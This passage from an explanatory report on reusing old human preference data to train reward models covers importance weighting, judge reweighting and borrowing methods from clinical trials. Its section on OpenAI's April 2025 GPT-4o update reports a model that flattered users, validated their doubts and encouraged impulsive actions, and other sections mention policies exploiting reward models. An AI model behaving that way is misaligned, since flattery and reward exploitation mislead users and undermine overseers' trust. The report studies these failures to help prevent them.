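A developer who cannot afford new judgements can instead give more weight to the old comparisons that most resemble what the new model writes. Ackermann and colleagues do this with importance weights, a standard statistical tool for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. For each comparison, the weight is:

weight = (new model's probability of answer 1 × new model's probability of answer 2) / (old model's probability of answer 1 × old model's probability of answer 2)

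Like an age discount, the weight multiplies the comparison's contribution to the reward model's training. But it depends only on the two answers and can be greater than 1.

In the blood pressure example, we can treat each kind of answer as a single answer. Suppose the old model wrote the cautious answer 50% of the time, the flawed direct one 40% and the accurate direct one 10%, while the new model writes them 25%, 5% and 70% of the time.

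| Pair | Old comparisons | Ratio for the cautious answer | Ratio for the direct answer | Weight | The comparisons count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and flawed direct | 80 | 25/50 = 0.5 | 5/40 = 0.125 | 0.0625 | 5 |
| Cautious and accurate direct | 20 | 25/50 = 0.5 | 70/10 = 7 | 3.5 | 70 |

The weighted share for the cautious answer is (5 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.3) / 75, or 33%, which is the correct figure for the new model's answers. The weaker reward model would now put direct answers 0.69 points ahead. It still cannot distinguish a flawed answer from an accurate one, but its scores are right on average for the new model's answers.

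The correction makes the estimate less precise because twenty comparisons now supply nearly all the weight. The error from chance is about what 23 equally weighted comparisons would give. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's error has an upper limit proportional to the largest weight. If that weight doubles, a developer needs roughly four times as many comparisons to keep the same limit.

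With real text the weights can become enormous, because small differences multiply over an answer's many tokens (words or word fragments). If the new model makes each token of two 100-token answers just 5% more probable, the pair's weight is about 17,000. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when a developer reuses answers written by a slightly earlier version of the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, try to limit the problem by leaving a token's weight at 1 if the token passes a test of whether the current model could have produced it. Most methods cap or discard large weights, which brings back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove (*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

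### Retraining in stages

The correct weights change whenever the policy does, so in principle the developer should retrain the reward model after every update, but this would take far too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead train the policy for k updates, recalculate the weights, retrain the reward model on the same old comparisons, and continue. In their language experiments, they retrained after every 100,000 answers the policy generated. Retraining more often gave worse results, possibly because each time they also had to restart a network that predicts the policy's rewards, and this network took time to become accurate.

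At each stage, after correcting the reward model for the current policy, they also made that policy the reference model for the distance penalty, in place of the starting policy.

They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts and on answering short chatbot requests. A large existing reward model labelled the comparisons and scored the results in place of human judges. The table shows how often it rated the trained model's answer above a reference answer.

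| Task and model | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
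| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

On summaries, three stages beat standard reinforcement learning by 9 to 28 points. On chat, the gain was only about 3 points, and much of it could be due to chance because each chat figure comes from a single run. When a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, replaced the simulated judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57% to 70%. For the smallest model, the extra work lengthened training from about nine hours to eleven.

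The importance weights probably did not produce most of this improvement. In a test on summaries with one run per method, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full three-stage method won 71.7%. Moving the reference model while keeping the original reward model achieved about two-thirds of that gain, winning 67.5%.

The weights also barely changed how much each comparison counted. To control their variance, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. A comparison could therefore gain at most 0.23% over its normal weight, however much likelier the new model was to write the answers. It could lose more, but only about 14% even if every token in two 106-token answers had become half as likely. They tried powers up to 0.03 and found no clear pattern, although every setting beat standard training.

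The rest of the gain may come from retraining itself. A new reward model makes somewhat different errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old one may lose that advantage. Testing a reward model retrained with equal weights would separate the two explanations, but the ablations do not include one. The toy problem gives clearer evidence that the weights themselves help, because Ackermann and colleagues used them at full strength there and the policy came close to the best possible reward.

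### What importance weights cannot correct

The formula leaves out people's opinions because it assumes they have not changed. The full formula also multiplies the weight by the chance that judges would make the recorded choice today, divided by the chance that they would have made it then. This ratio is 1 if opinions have stayed the same. Otherwise, the developer needs to know today's opinions to calculate it, which are what the reward model is supposed to learn.

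Reweighting can make estimates worse when opinions have changed. Suppose people have become more wary of medical advice from chatbots, and 60% now prefer the cautious answer to an accurate direct one, up from 30%. The true share preferring the cautious answer among the new model's answers is now 61%. The importance-weighted estimate is still 33%, while the unweighted estimate is 70%, which is closer to the truth. Reweighting does worse here because it puts most of the weight on the comparisons for which opinions have shifted.

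The weights also cannot supply evidence about a kind of answer that is missing from the old data. Language models give every possible text some probability, so the old model could in theory have written any answer the new one writes. But if it wrote an accurate direct answer once in a million attempts, the 100 old pairs would almost certainly contain none. Every pair would then compare a cautious answer with a flawed one, and all the pairs would have equal weights. The share for the cautious answer would be about 80% before and after the correction, with no sign that the new model's typical answer was missing.

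The developer also needs to know how likely the old model was to write each stored answer. This is easy to find out if the developer has a copy of the old model or somebody recorded the probabilities at the time. Many collections contain answers from several models, and some of those models have since been withdrawn. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open how to use comparisons from other models.

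Weighted preference optimization, an existing method, doesn't need the old model's probabilities. It multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by only the new model's probabilities for the two answers. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the old model was equally likely to write every answer. In the blood pressure example, the method would give the cautious answer 41%, which is closer to the correct 33% than the unweighted 70% but still too high because flawed answers are so common in the old data. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, it did slightly better than DPO on three of the four summary models and worse on both chat models.

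### Keeping every round's comparisons

Developers who collect new comparisons still have to decide what to do with the old ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of feedback and compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. In each round, the latest model answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a fixed simulated judge chose between the two answers. The reward model then trained on the newest comparisons alone, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample drawn from all rounds so far and equal in size to one round.

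Keeping all the labels gave the best true reward, which is the score from the simulated judge. The advantage was clearest after the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. With only one round of feedback, heavy training pushed the true reward below zero. All three approaches avoided this collapse. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

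Much of the advantage came from having more data. By the fourth round, the full collection held 4,000 comparisons, four times as many as the newest round alone. The fixed-size sample replaced about three-quarters of the newest comparisons with older ones and still did slightly better than the newest round alone. In this experiment, comparisons of an earlier model's answers were about as useful as comparisons of the current model's.

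One reason may be that Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the same model each round in this experiment, so it passed again through the kinds of answer that the early comparisons covered. A developer who continues from the latest model might find those comparisons less useful. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing, but it worked badly for a different reason. A policy that had learned to exploit one reward model usually failed to recover under the next.

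The simulated judge never changed its preferences, so the experiment tests only the effect of reusing labels on old answers. Every stored label was as correct in the fourth round as in the first, and when there is no drift, the best-weight formula from trial statistics also gives old data full weight. If the judges had been people whose opinions had shifted, the oldest comparisons would have introduced some bias, which might have outweighed the benefit of the 3,000 extra labels. The models were also very small. The main reward model had 70 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the models Nie and colleagues used.

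### When old answers train a model better

Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO mainly on its latest comparisons, so that the training answers would be close to the model's own. But *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some models learn more from other models' stored answers than from their own.

The researchers trained several models on the same prompts, using either stored answers from a public dataset or answers the model had just written. One automatic judge labelled both sets, so the labels were equally recent and only the answers differed. The table shows the change in each model's win rate on a standard test, in percentage points. The second column shows how often, before training, the judge preferred the model's own answers to the stored ones.

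| Model | Own answers preferred | Gain from stored answers | Gain from own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on stored answers | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on its own answers | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so comparing two of its own attempts teaches it little about what a good answer looks like. It benefits more from varied answers by other models. Once it writes well, comparisons between its own answers help it refine what it already does.

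To test the effects of quality and variety apart from who wrote the answers, they also trained Zephyr on answers by Llama 3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. Used first, the Llama 3 answers raised the win rate by only 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers did. Used after a round of training on the varied stored answers, they raised it by 8.6 points. The Llama 3 answers were off-policy both times, so that alone does not explain the difference.

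Developers can therefore use the comparison in the table's second column as a quick test. If the judge prefers the stored answers to the model's own, the stored ones are probably the better training data. The test was right in four of the five rows and wrong for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. By the same test, a strong new model would usually do better with fresh answers, since its own should easily beat those that weaker models wrote several years ago.

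The best choice can also vary by task. *SIMPLEMIX: Frustratingly Simple Mixing of Off- and On-policy Data in Language Model Preference Learning* (2025) reports that a model's own answers helped most with mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong, while stored answers helped more with creative writing and personal recommendations. Mixing the two worked better than using the same total amount of data from either source alone. A question about ibuprofen combines both kinds of task, because the drug interaction is a matter of fact and how cautious the answer should be is partly a matter of taste.

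### Filtering old comparisons for relevance

Some researchers select the relevant old comparisons instead of weighting them all, so they don't need the old model's probabilities. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, started with about 75,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They had their current model answer the stored prompts, measured how similar its answers were in style to the stored ones, and trained a reward model on 2,000 of the closest matches. After a round of reinforcement learning, they filtered again using the updated model. They tried four versions of the filter, differing in whether the chosen answer, the rejected answer or both had to be similar.

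After two rounds, models trained with the filtered comparisons won 53% to 59% of contests against a model trained with 2,000 random ones, so choosing relevant comparisons helped a little when the amount of data was the same. Against a model trained with all 75,000 comparisons, the models trained with filtered ones won only 36% to 40% of contests after the first round. After the second round, the models from two filters won 55% and those from the other two won 41%.

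The late wins are hard to interpret. The filter that did best against 2,000 random comparisons still lost to the full set, as did others. One of the filters that won had risen from 36% to 55% in a single round. Each figure comes from 1,000 contests, which puts sampling error under 2 points, so the erratic results probably come from differences between training runs. The policy was GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, and another language model judged the contests. The clearest benefit was speed. Each filtered round took about an hour and a half, while training with the full set took 56 hours.

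Similar style is also a poor guide to relevance when the substance has changed. A direct answer that gets a drug interaction wrong reads much like an accurate one. In the blood pressure example, the filter could keep all 80 pairs with flawed direct answers because they closely match what the new model writes, and the reward model would still score the cautious answer higher.

*Can RLHF Be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reuses existing reward models that are relevant but imperfect, and chooses which of the resulting policies to learn from by win rate rather than by resemblance. The paper shows that, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, a policy that earns nearly the best possible reward must also cover the answers that the best policy would write. Measuring win rates requires some current judgements, but choosing between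 a handful of old models may take far fewer than training a new reward model.

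## Feedback from different people or for a different purpose

Preference data that are recent and concern the right kind of answer can still be a poor guide for training a new model if the judges differ from the model's users, or if the developer collected the judgements for another purpose. Trial statisticians face a similar problem when researchers have tested a treatment mainly in adults and a regulator has to decide whether it works in children.

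### A lupus drug in adults and children

Lupus is a chronic disease in which the immune system attacks the patient's own tissues. Belimumab is an antibody that shortens the life of some of the immune cells involved. In 2011 the FDA approved it for adults and required the manufacturer to test it in children. Brunner, Abud-Mendoza and colleagues (2020), in *Safety and efficacy of intravenous belimumab in children with systemic lupus erythematosus*, report that 29 centres in 10 countries took more than four years to enrol 93 patients aged 5 to 17. All the patients continued their usual treatment, while 53 also received belimumab and 40 a placebo. Patients counted as responders if, after a year, their disease activity score had fallen by at least four points with no clear worsening on two other measures.

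FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-Disciplinary Review and Evaluation* presents these results alongside those of the two adult trials. The odds ratio is the odds of responding on belimumab divided by the odds on placebo, so a value above 1 favours the drug.

| Trial | Response on placebo | Response on belimumab | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 17 of 39 (44%) | 28 of 53 (53%) | 1.5 | 0.6 to 3.5 |
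| Adults, first trial | 93 of 275 (34%) | 118 of 273 (43%) | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Adults, second trial | 125 of 287 (44%) | 167 of 290 (58%) | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.6 |

The children's result looks much like the adults', but on its own it does not rule out that the drug is harmful. If the true response rates were 44% and 53%, a trial would need about 920 children for an 80% chance of a significant result. Recruiting them at the pace of the first trial would take more than 40 years.

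### The tipping point

In December 2018, when the children's results were already known, the FDA asked the company to combine them with the adult data. The company used a robust mixture prior, which put some weight on the adult result and the rest on a sceptical prior centred on no effect. The sceptical prior carried as much information as one child in each group. The company repeated the calculation for weights on the adult result from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, rather than defending a single weight.

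| Weight on the adult result | Odds ratio, 95% interval | Probability that belimumab works in children |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 to 3.25 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 0.70 to 2.94 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 0.79 to 2.59 | 94% |
| 0.50 | 0.99 to 2.18 | 97% |
| 0.55 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.27 to 2.01 | over 99% |

This is a tipping-point analysis, in which the analyst varies a doubtful assumption until the conclusion changes, then asks whether the assumption is believable at that point. Here the probability first passed the usual 97.5% threshold at a weight of 0.55. The FDA's statisticians got the same tipping point from their own model, which adjusted for age and for how active the disease was at the start. Pottackal, Travis and colleagues (2019) describe the weight in *Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children* as a degree of belief that the drug has similar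 effects in children and adults. They considered a belief of at least 55% reasonable, and the agency approved the drug for children in April 2019.

A weight of 0.55 in this method does not mean that each adult counts as 0.55 of a child. A power prior, which does discount each record, would reach the same threshold at a weight of about 0.2. Even at that discount, the 1,125 patients in the adult trials would add the equivalent of about 225 patients to a trial with 92.

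### The medical grounds for borrowing

Clinical reviewers, not statisticians, had to judge whether the weight was reasonable. *LEADER 3D*, an FDA case study for developers of rare-disease drugs, lists their reasons. The disease takes a similar course in adults and children, and the patients in the three trials had mostly similar characteristics at the start. All three trials defined a response the same way. The same dose by body weight also produced similar drug levels in the blood.

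The drug had the expected biological effect too. After a year, the median count of naive B cells, a type of immune cell, had fallen by 77% in children on belimumab and 27% in those on placebo. The FDA found such changes consistent with those in adults. Some other clinical results also favored belimumab. Brunner and colleagues report that 17% of the children on belimumab had a severe flare, compared with 35% on placebo. But they found little difference in the share of children whose response lasted from week 44 to week 52, which was 43% on belimumab and 41% on placebo.

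There were also reasons for doubt. Lupus that begins in childhood affects the kidneys and brain more often, and the FDA cites research in which these patients had about three times the death rate of patients who fell ill as adults. A more severe disease could still respond equally well to the drug, and the trial had excluded children with the most serious kidney and brain disease. The evidence is thinner for younger children, because only 13 of the 93 patients were under 12 and just three of those received the placebo. The approval from the age of five therefore depends heavily on drug levels in the blood and on results in older patients.

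### What the tipping point left out

The adult data gained weight easily because the sceptical prior covered such a wide range of effects that the adult result nearly always fitted the children's data better. With a starting weight of 0.55, the mixture formula gives the adult result a weight of about 0.89 once the children's data are included. If the same share of children had responded in both groups, the weight would still have risen from 0.55 to about 0.82, and the analysis would have given a 91% probability that the drug works. The weight would have fallen only if fewer than about 35% of the children on belimumab had responded, compared with 44% on placebo.

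A stronger sceptical prior, worth ten children in each group instead of one, would have raised the tipping point to about 0.76. The reviewers might still have accepted that, given how much medical evidence they had, but the published analysis varied only the weight.

The reviewers also judged a weight of 0.55 reasonable after learning that it was enough. This is less worrying than choosing a convenient weight in private, because the company reported every value and readers can disagree with the reviewers. The FDA still recommends planning such analyses before anyone sees the data.

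A developer can run the same check on preference data. In the blood pressure example, the tipping point is a weight of one tenth. If the old judges get more weight than that, their preference for the cautious answer prevails. To decide whether they should get even that much, the developer needs to know who they were.

### Datasets that record who the judges are

Most preference datasets include no information about the people who gave the ratings. PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), was an early large exception. Its participants came from 75 countries and filled in a detailed profile before rating answers in about 8,000 conversations. The samples from the United States and Britain matched the census on several characteristics. The ranking of the models depended on who was sampled and what they discussed, a result that is still relevant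 even though the models are now obsolete.

In PRISM, the effect of participants' tastes is hard to separate from the effect of their prompts. Participants wrote their own prompts, and people of different ages and backgrounds tended to raise different topics. If older participants preferred one model, they may have had different tastes, or they may have asked questions that the model answered well.

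Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, made the comparison more direct by asking people to choose among prepared answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The variation was in values, such as how much an answer respected tradition or emphasised personal freedom.

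Developers usually ask people to compare several answers from one model. If all the answers reflect the same values, judges with different values cannot show their preference by choosing among them, so recruiting more varied judges does not help. A thousand people from rural India could compare two answers that both tell the man with high blood pressure to ask a pharmacist, and the developer would still not know how many judges wanted a direct answer.

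Zhang and colleagues found that prompting a model to write deliberately different answers made these preferences much easier to learn. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

Pooled feedback can still be useful when groups differ. The model that Kirk and colleagues trained on everyone's PRISM ratings still beat the original nearly two years later, and adapting it to each person helped only slightly more. Separating people may help more on questions of values than in ordinary conversation. Son and colleagues tested age discounts on drift between countries simulated from a survey of opinions, which is a limitation because such a survey cannot replace a measurement of preferences between answers.

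### Reweighting the judges

If a dataset records who the judges are, a developer can correct for a panel with the wrong mix of people. Each judgement from group g gets the weight:

weight = group g's share of the users / group g's share of the judges

In the blood pressure example, judgements from people near a doctor get a weight of 0.25/0.75, or one-third, and those from people far from one get 0.75/0.25, or 3. Because 80% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer the cautious answer, these weights lower its share from 70% to 50%.

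The correction reduces precision. The 25 judges who live far from a doctor now supply three-quarters of the total weight, so the error from chance is about what 43 equally weighted judges would give. If only five of the 100 judges had lived far from a doctor, each of those five would have a weight of 15, and the error would be about what nine equally weighted judges would give.

If there are no such judges, the formula divides by zero. It requires what statisticians call positivity, which Wang and colleagues describe as sufficient overlap between the two populations in the characteristics that matter. A developer can avoid the problem by merging the absent group with one that is present, for example by using rural Americans to represent rural Indians. The formula then produces a number, but its accuracy depends on an assumption that the data cannot test. The FDA made this kind of assumption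 about young children with lupus and had blood levels and cell counts to support it, whereas no comparable measurement exists for people's opinions about chatbots.

Reweighting can also fail when members of a group disagree. Suppose that 20 of the 25 judges who lived far from a doctor were young and 30% of them preferred the cautious answer, while the other five were over 65 and 80% of them preferred it, which together gives the recorded 40%. If half of the users who live far from a doctor are over 65, the correct figure is 55% for those users and 61% for all users, not the 50% the developer got by reweighting by distance alone. Reweighting by age as well would fix this, but five people would then represent more than a third of the users.

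Even when the average is correct, a developer who looks only at it can miss a disagreement they need to know about. If users are split 50-50, a single reward model gives the two answers equal scores, and whichever one the chatbot gives will disappoint half of them. If the chatbot gave the cautious answer to people near a doctor and the direct answer to everyone else, 65% of users would get the one they preferred. The other 35% disagree with most of their own group, and the chatbot could give them their preferred answer only by learning what each person wants.

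### Reward models tested on somebody else's preferences

A developer who reuses a public dataset usually changes the judges, the prompts, the answers and the labelling guide at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of these changes in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained each reward model on one of three helpfulness datasets or one of three harmlessness datasets, then tested it on all three datasets in its category without further training.

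The helpfulness datasets differ in who labeled them and how long their answers are. Anthropic Helpful contains people's choices between two short answers, and the preferred answers average 56 tokens. In HelpSteer3, several people graded each pair, and the preferred answers average 389 tokens. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. The table shows how often a reward model, built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the original labels, picked the preferred answer.

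| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On helpfulness, the Llama reward model scored highest on each test set when it was trained on data from the same source. Training on a different helpfulness dataset lowered scores by 8.4 points, averaged over this model and a similar one from the Qwen family. For harmlessness the average drop was only 2 points, and borrowed data sometimes did better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safer and less safe answers, the Llama model scored 89.3% when trained on that dataset's own labels and 96.5% when trained on RAIL, which is less than a third the size. The Qwen model showed the same pattern. Le and colleagues do not explain this result, but it shows that training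 data from the same source as the test set is not always the best.

Le and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test whether a large model can learn from a smaller one's judgements. They trained a small reward model on half of a dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained the large model on those labels. They then measured how far the large model's accuracy exceeded the small model's.

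Some gains on familiar data disappeared on other datasets. When the source was Anthropic Harmless, the large Llama model beat its small teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but did no better than the teacher on RAIL. With a variant of the method that rewards confident predictions, it gained 3.3 points on the familiar data and lost 0.3 on RAIL. With the same variant, the Qwen model gained 1.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF but lost 0.4 on Anthropic Harmless. Differences this small could be chance, but in each case a developer who had tested only on familiar data would have expected an improvement on the other dataset too.

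The paper's title suggests a more general problem than its results show. With the plain method, the large model beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, and the only loss was 0.04 points. But changing the dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points even with the original labels, and replacing those labels with the small model's lowered it by another 1.2.

Le and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the large model's internal representation of each answer close to what it was before training. This cut the extra loss from the small model's labels to 0.2 points, but it did not remove the 5.2-point loss from changing the dataset. In one case where the source data rewarded something different, neither a larger model nor better labels helped. The large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with the penalty and 58.4% with the original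 labels, while the small model scored 59.4%.

A reward model can be worse at choosing between answers when it is trained on feedback from a different dataset. In a test on UltraFeedback, the plain version of the Llama reward model picked the best of four answers 53.6% of the time when trained on UltraFeedback data and 45.2% of the time when trained on HelpSteer3.

Because the datasets differed in so many ways, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the change of judges and how much from longer answers or a different labelling guide. The experiment also stayed within one purpose at a time, so it did not test whether helpfulness data can train a model to be harmless, which is a larger change than any in the table.

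### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback can also measure the wrong thing even when it comes from the right people and is about the right product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI writes that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

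OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

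The ratings were recent, so their age was not the problem. They also came from ChatGPT's own users, so there was no obvious mismatch between the raters and the people using the model. Discounting old data would have left these ratings at full weight, and reweighting them by the raters' country or age group would not have corrected for a preference for flattery that many groups share.

The problem was the purpose of the feedback, since a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at that moment. Someone who asks whether to quit a job to pursue a risky business idea may give a thumbs-up to warm encouragement and regret the advice a year later. Users may also be rating flattery directed at them, which a paid judge reading the same conversation has less reason to enjoy. Most users never press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the ratings come from people who felt strongly enough to respond.

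OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but an invented example shows how several harmless changes can cause harm when combined. Suppose the total reward is the main score plus w times the thumbs score. A flattering answer gets a main score 1 point lower than a frank one, but a thumbs score 2 points higher.

| Change | Flattering answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | −1.0 |
| Add the thumbs signal at w = 0.3 | −0.4 |
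| Reduce the main signal's penalty from 1 point to 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Make both changes | +0.2 |

Each change on its own leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they reverse the order. The tipping point for w falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when the main signal weakens, so a weight that was safe in one version of the training may be unsafe in the next. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes looked beneficial individually. Those changes also included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

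OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. But the comparison had the same weakness as the thumbs signal, because both measured people's short-term reactions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a release, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when users in a trial prefer the new version.

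## A worked plan for reusing an old preference dataset

As of early December 2026, no published paper appears to apply the borrowing methods of clinical trials to training on preference data. The plan below is therefore a proposal for an invented dataset. It starts from platform trials, whose analysts have to combine old and new data from a single study that changes while it runs.

### Controls from earlier in the same trial

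A platform trial compares several treatments with one shared control group, and its organisers add new treatments over the years. When a treatment joins late, the control group already includes patients who enrolled before it was available. Trialists call these patients non-concurrent controls. They entered the same trial as the later controls, so they meet most of Pocock's conditions for acceptable past controls, but their outcomes can still differ. *Causal Survival Analysis in Platform Trials with Non-Concurrent Controls* (2026) gives the example of ACTT, a trial of COVID-19 treatments. Pooling all the controls may make the result more precise, but it can also bias it if the mix of patients changes during enrolment.

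Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, work through the simplest case. A trial starts with drug A and a control group, then adds drug B in a second period. Drug A's patients received the same treatment in both periods, so any change in their results shows how outcomes drifted. The analyst adds that change to the old controls' result and averages it with the new controls' result:

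estimated control result now = (1 − ϱ) × new controls + ϱ × (old controls + change in drug A's patients)

The weight ϱ (rho) is also the fraction by which the variance falls compared with using the new controls alone. If the control group and drug A have the same number of patients in both periods, ϱ is 0.25. Adding more old patients to both groups raises ϱ, but never above 0.5.

Suppose that in a depression trial the controls improve by 8 points on a symptom scale in the first period and 10 in the second, perhaps because promising new drugs have raised everyone's expectations. Drug A's patients improve by 11 points in the first period and 12.6 in the second. Adding that 1.6-point change to the old controls' 8 gives a corrected figure of 9.6, and with ϱ at 0.25 the combined estimate is 9.9. Simple pooling would give 9, so a useless drug B whose patients improved by 10 points would appear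 to help by one point.

The adjustment is unbiased, whatever the trend's shape, if the trend is the same in every group and adds to the treatment effect on the model's scale. For yes-or-no outcomes that scale is usually log-odds, on which equal trends look unequal in percentage points. For example, the shift in log-odds that raises the controls' response rate from 70% to 75% raises a drug's response rate from 81% to only about 85%.

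If the trends differ, the difference biases the corrected result. For example, a treatment for an infection might work against one variant but not the next, so its patients would do worse for a reason that doesn't affect the controls. In some simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues, unequal trends pushed the type I error rate above 10%, against a target of 2.5%. Letting drug A have its own trend in the model removes this bias, but the old controls then contribute nothing to the estimated effect. They also contribute nothing if the analyst leaves drug A out of the model, because the new controls are then the only evidence about the second period.

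Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, extended the method to trials with up to ten treatments. When each treatment left before the next one joined, the adjustment gave no more power than using concurrent controls alone. Fitting smooth curves to the trend recovered about 3 percentage points of power in that case, but raised the type I error rate when outcomes jumped suddenly. Other published methods share the main assumption. Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022), in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*, note that two of them also estimate the trend from all the treatment groups and use it to correct the older controls.

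### Judging the same comparisons in every round

A developer could create the equivalent of drug A by having people judge the same set of comparisons in every round of data collection. These anchor comparisons would keep the same prompts, answers and labelling guide, so any change in the verdicts would have to come from the judges or chance. The developer could then correct the old labels on other comparisons by the same amount. Chen and colleagues did something similar with Chatbot Arena votes, using unchanged models to estimate how strict visitors had become.

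A developer can start now, because every comparison in an old dataset has already been judged once. Some of these can be judged again as anchors, mixed unmarked among the new comparisons throughout the round. The same judges should see both, because otherwise a difference between two groups of judges could look like drift. Anchors become less useful as judges start to recognise them or as the old answers come to look clumsy. Replacing a third of them each round would keep enough overlap between rounds, which simulations by Krotka and colleagues suggest is essential.

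The correction should use log-odds, as the Bradley-Terry model does. A shift that lowers one set of comparisons from 60% to 54% would lower another only from 90% to about 88%.

Anchors are expensive for what they provide. If all judgements are about equally noisy, the variance formula for platform trials implies that the corrected old labels on a topic are worth:

1 / (1/old labels + 1/old anchor judgements + 1/new anchor judgements)

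With 10,000 old labels and 2,000 anchor judgements in each round, this comes to about 900 new labels. The result is always smaller than the number of new anchor judgements, so a developer interested in one topic would do better to spend the money on new labels for that topic. Anchors are worthwhile only if the same set can correct many topics, which requires opinion on all of them to have shifted by about the same amount. For a topic with 400 new labels of its own, the correction in this example would reduce the error only if the topic's drift was within about 3 points of the anchors' drift.

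### Subtracting the bias in training

The closest existing method for training on preferences corrects labels from an AI judge. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start with many comparisons that only an AI has labelled and a few that people have labelled. They have the AI label the second set too, so that each of those comparisons has both kinds of label. The difference between the two DPO losses on that set estimates the AI's bias, and they subtract it:

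corrected loss = loss with AI labels on the large set − (loss with AI labels on the small set − loss with human labels on the small set)

If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, importance weights adjust for the difference. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the method did better than simply mixing the two kinds of label.

A developer could adapt Xia and colleagues' method by replacing the AI labels with old human labels and the human labels with new ones, though Xia and colleagues did not study old and new human labels. If the anchors were a random sample of the old dataset, their average bias would match the dataset's, apart from chance, so the correction would not require every topic to have drifted equally.

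Chance could still be a serious problem, because one person's verdict is a poor predictor of another's. Suppose a developer has 10,000 old labels, of which 60% favour the cautious answer, and asks new judges about 400 of the same pairs. If 54% of the new labels favour the cautious answer and the old and new labels agree on 70% of the pairs, the corrected share has a typical error of 2.8 percentage points. Using only the new labels would give a typical error of 2.5 points. Giving the old labels about 40% of their full weight, both in the overall share and in the correction, would reduce it to 2.3 points, the same improvement as adding about 75 new labels.

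### What 10,000 old comparisons are worth

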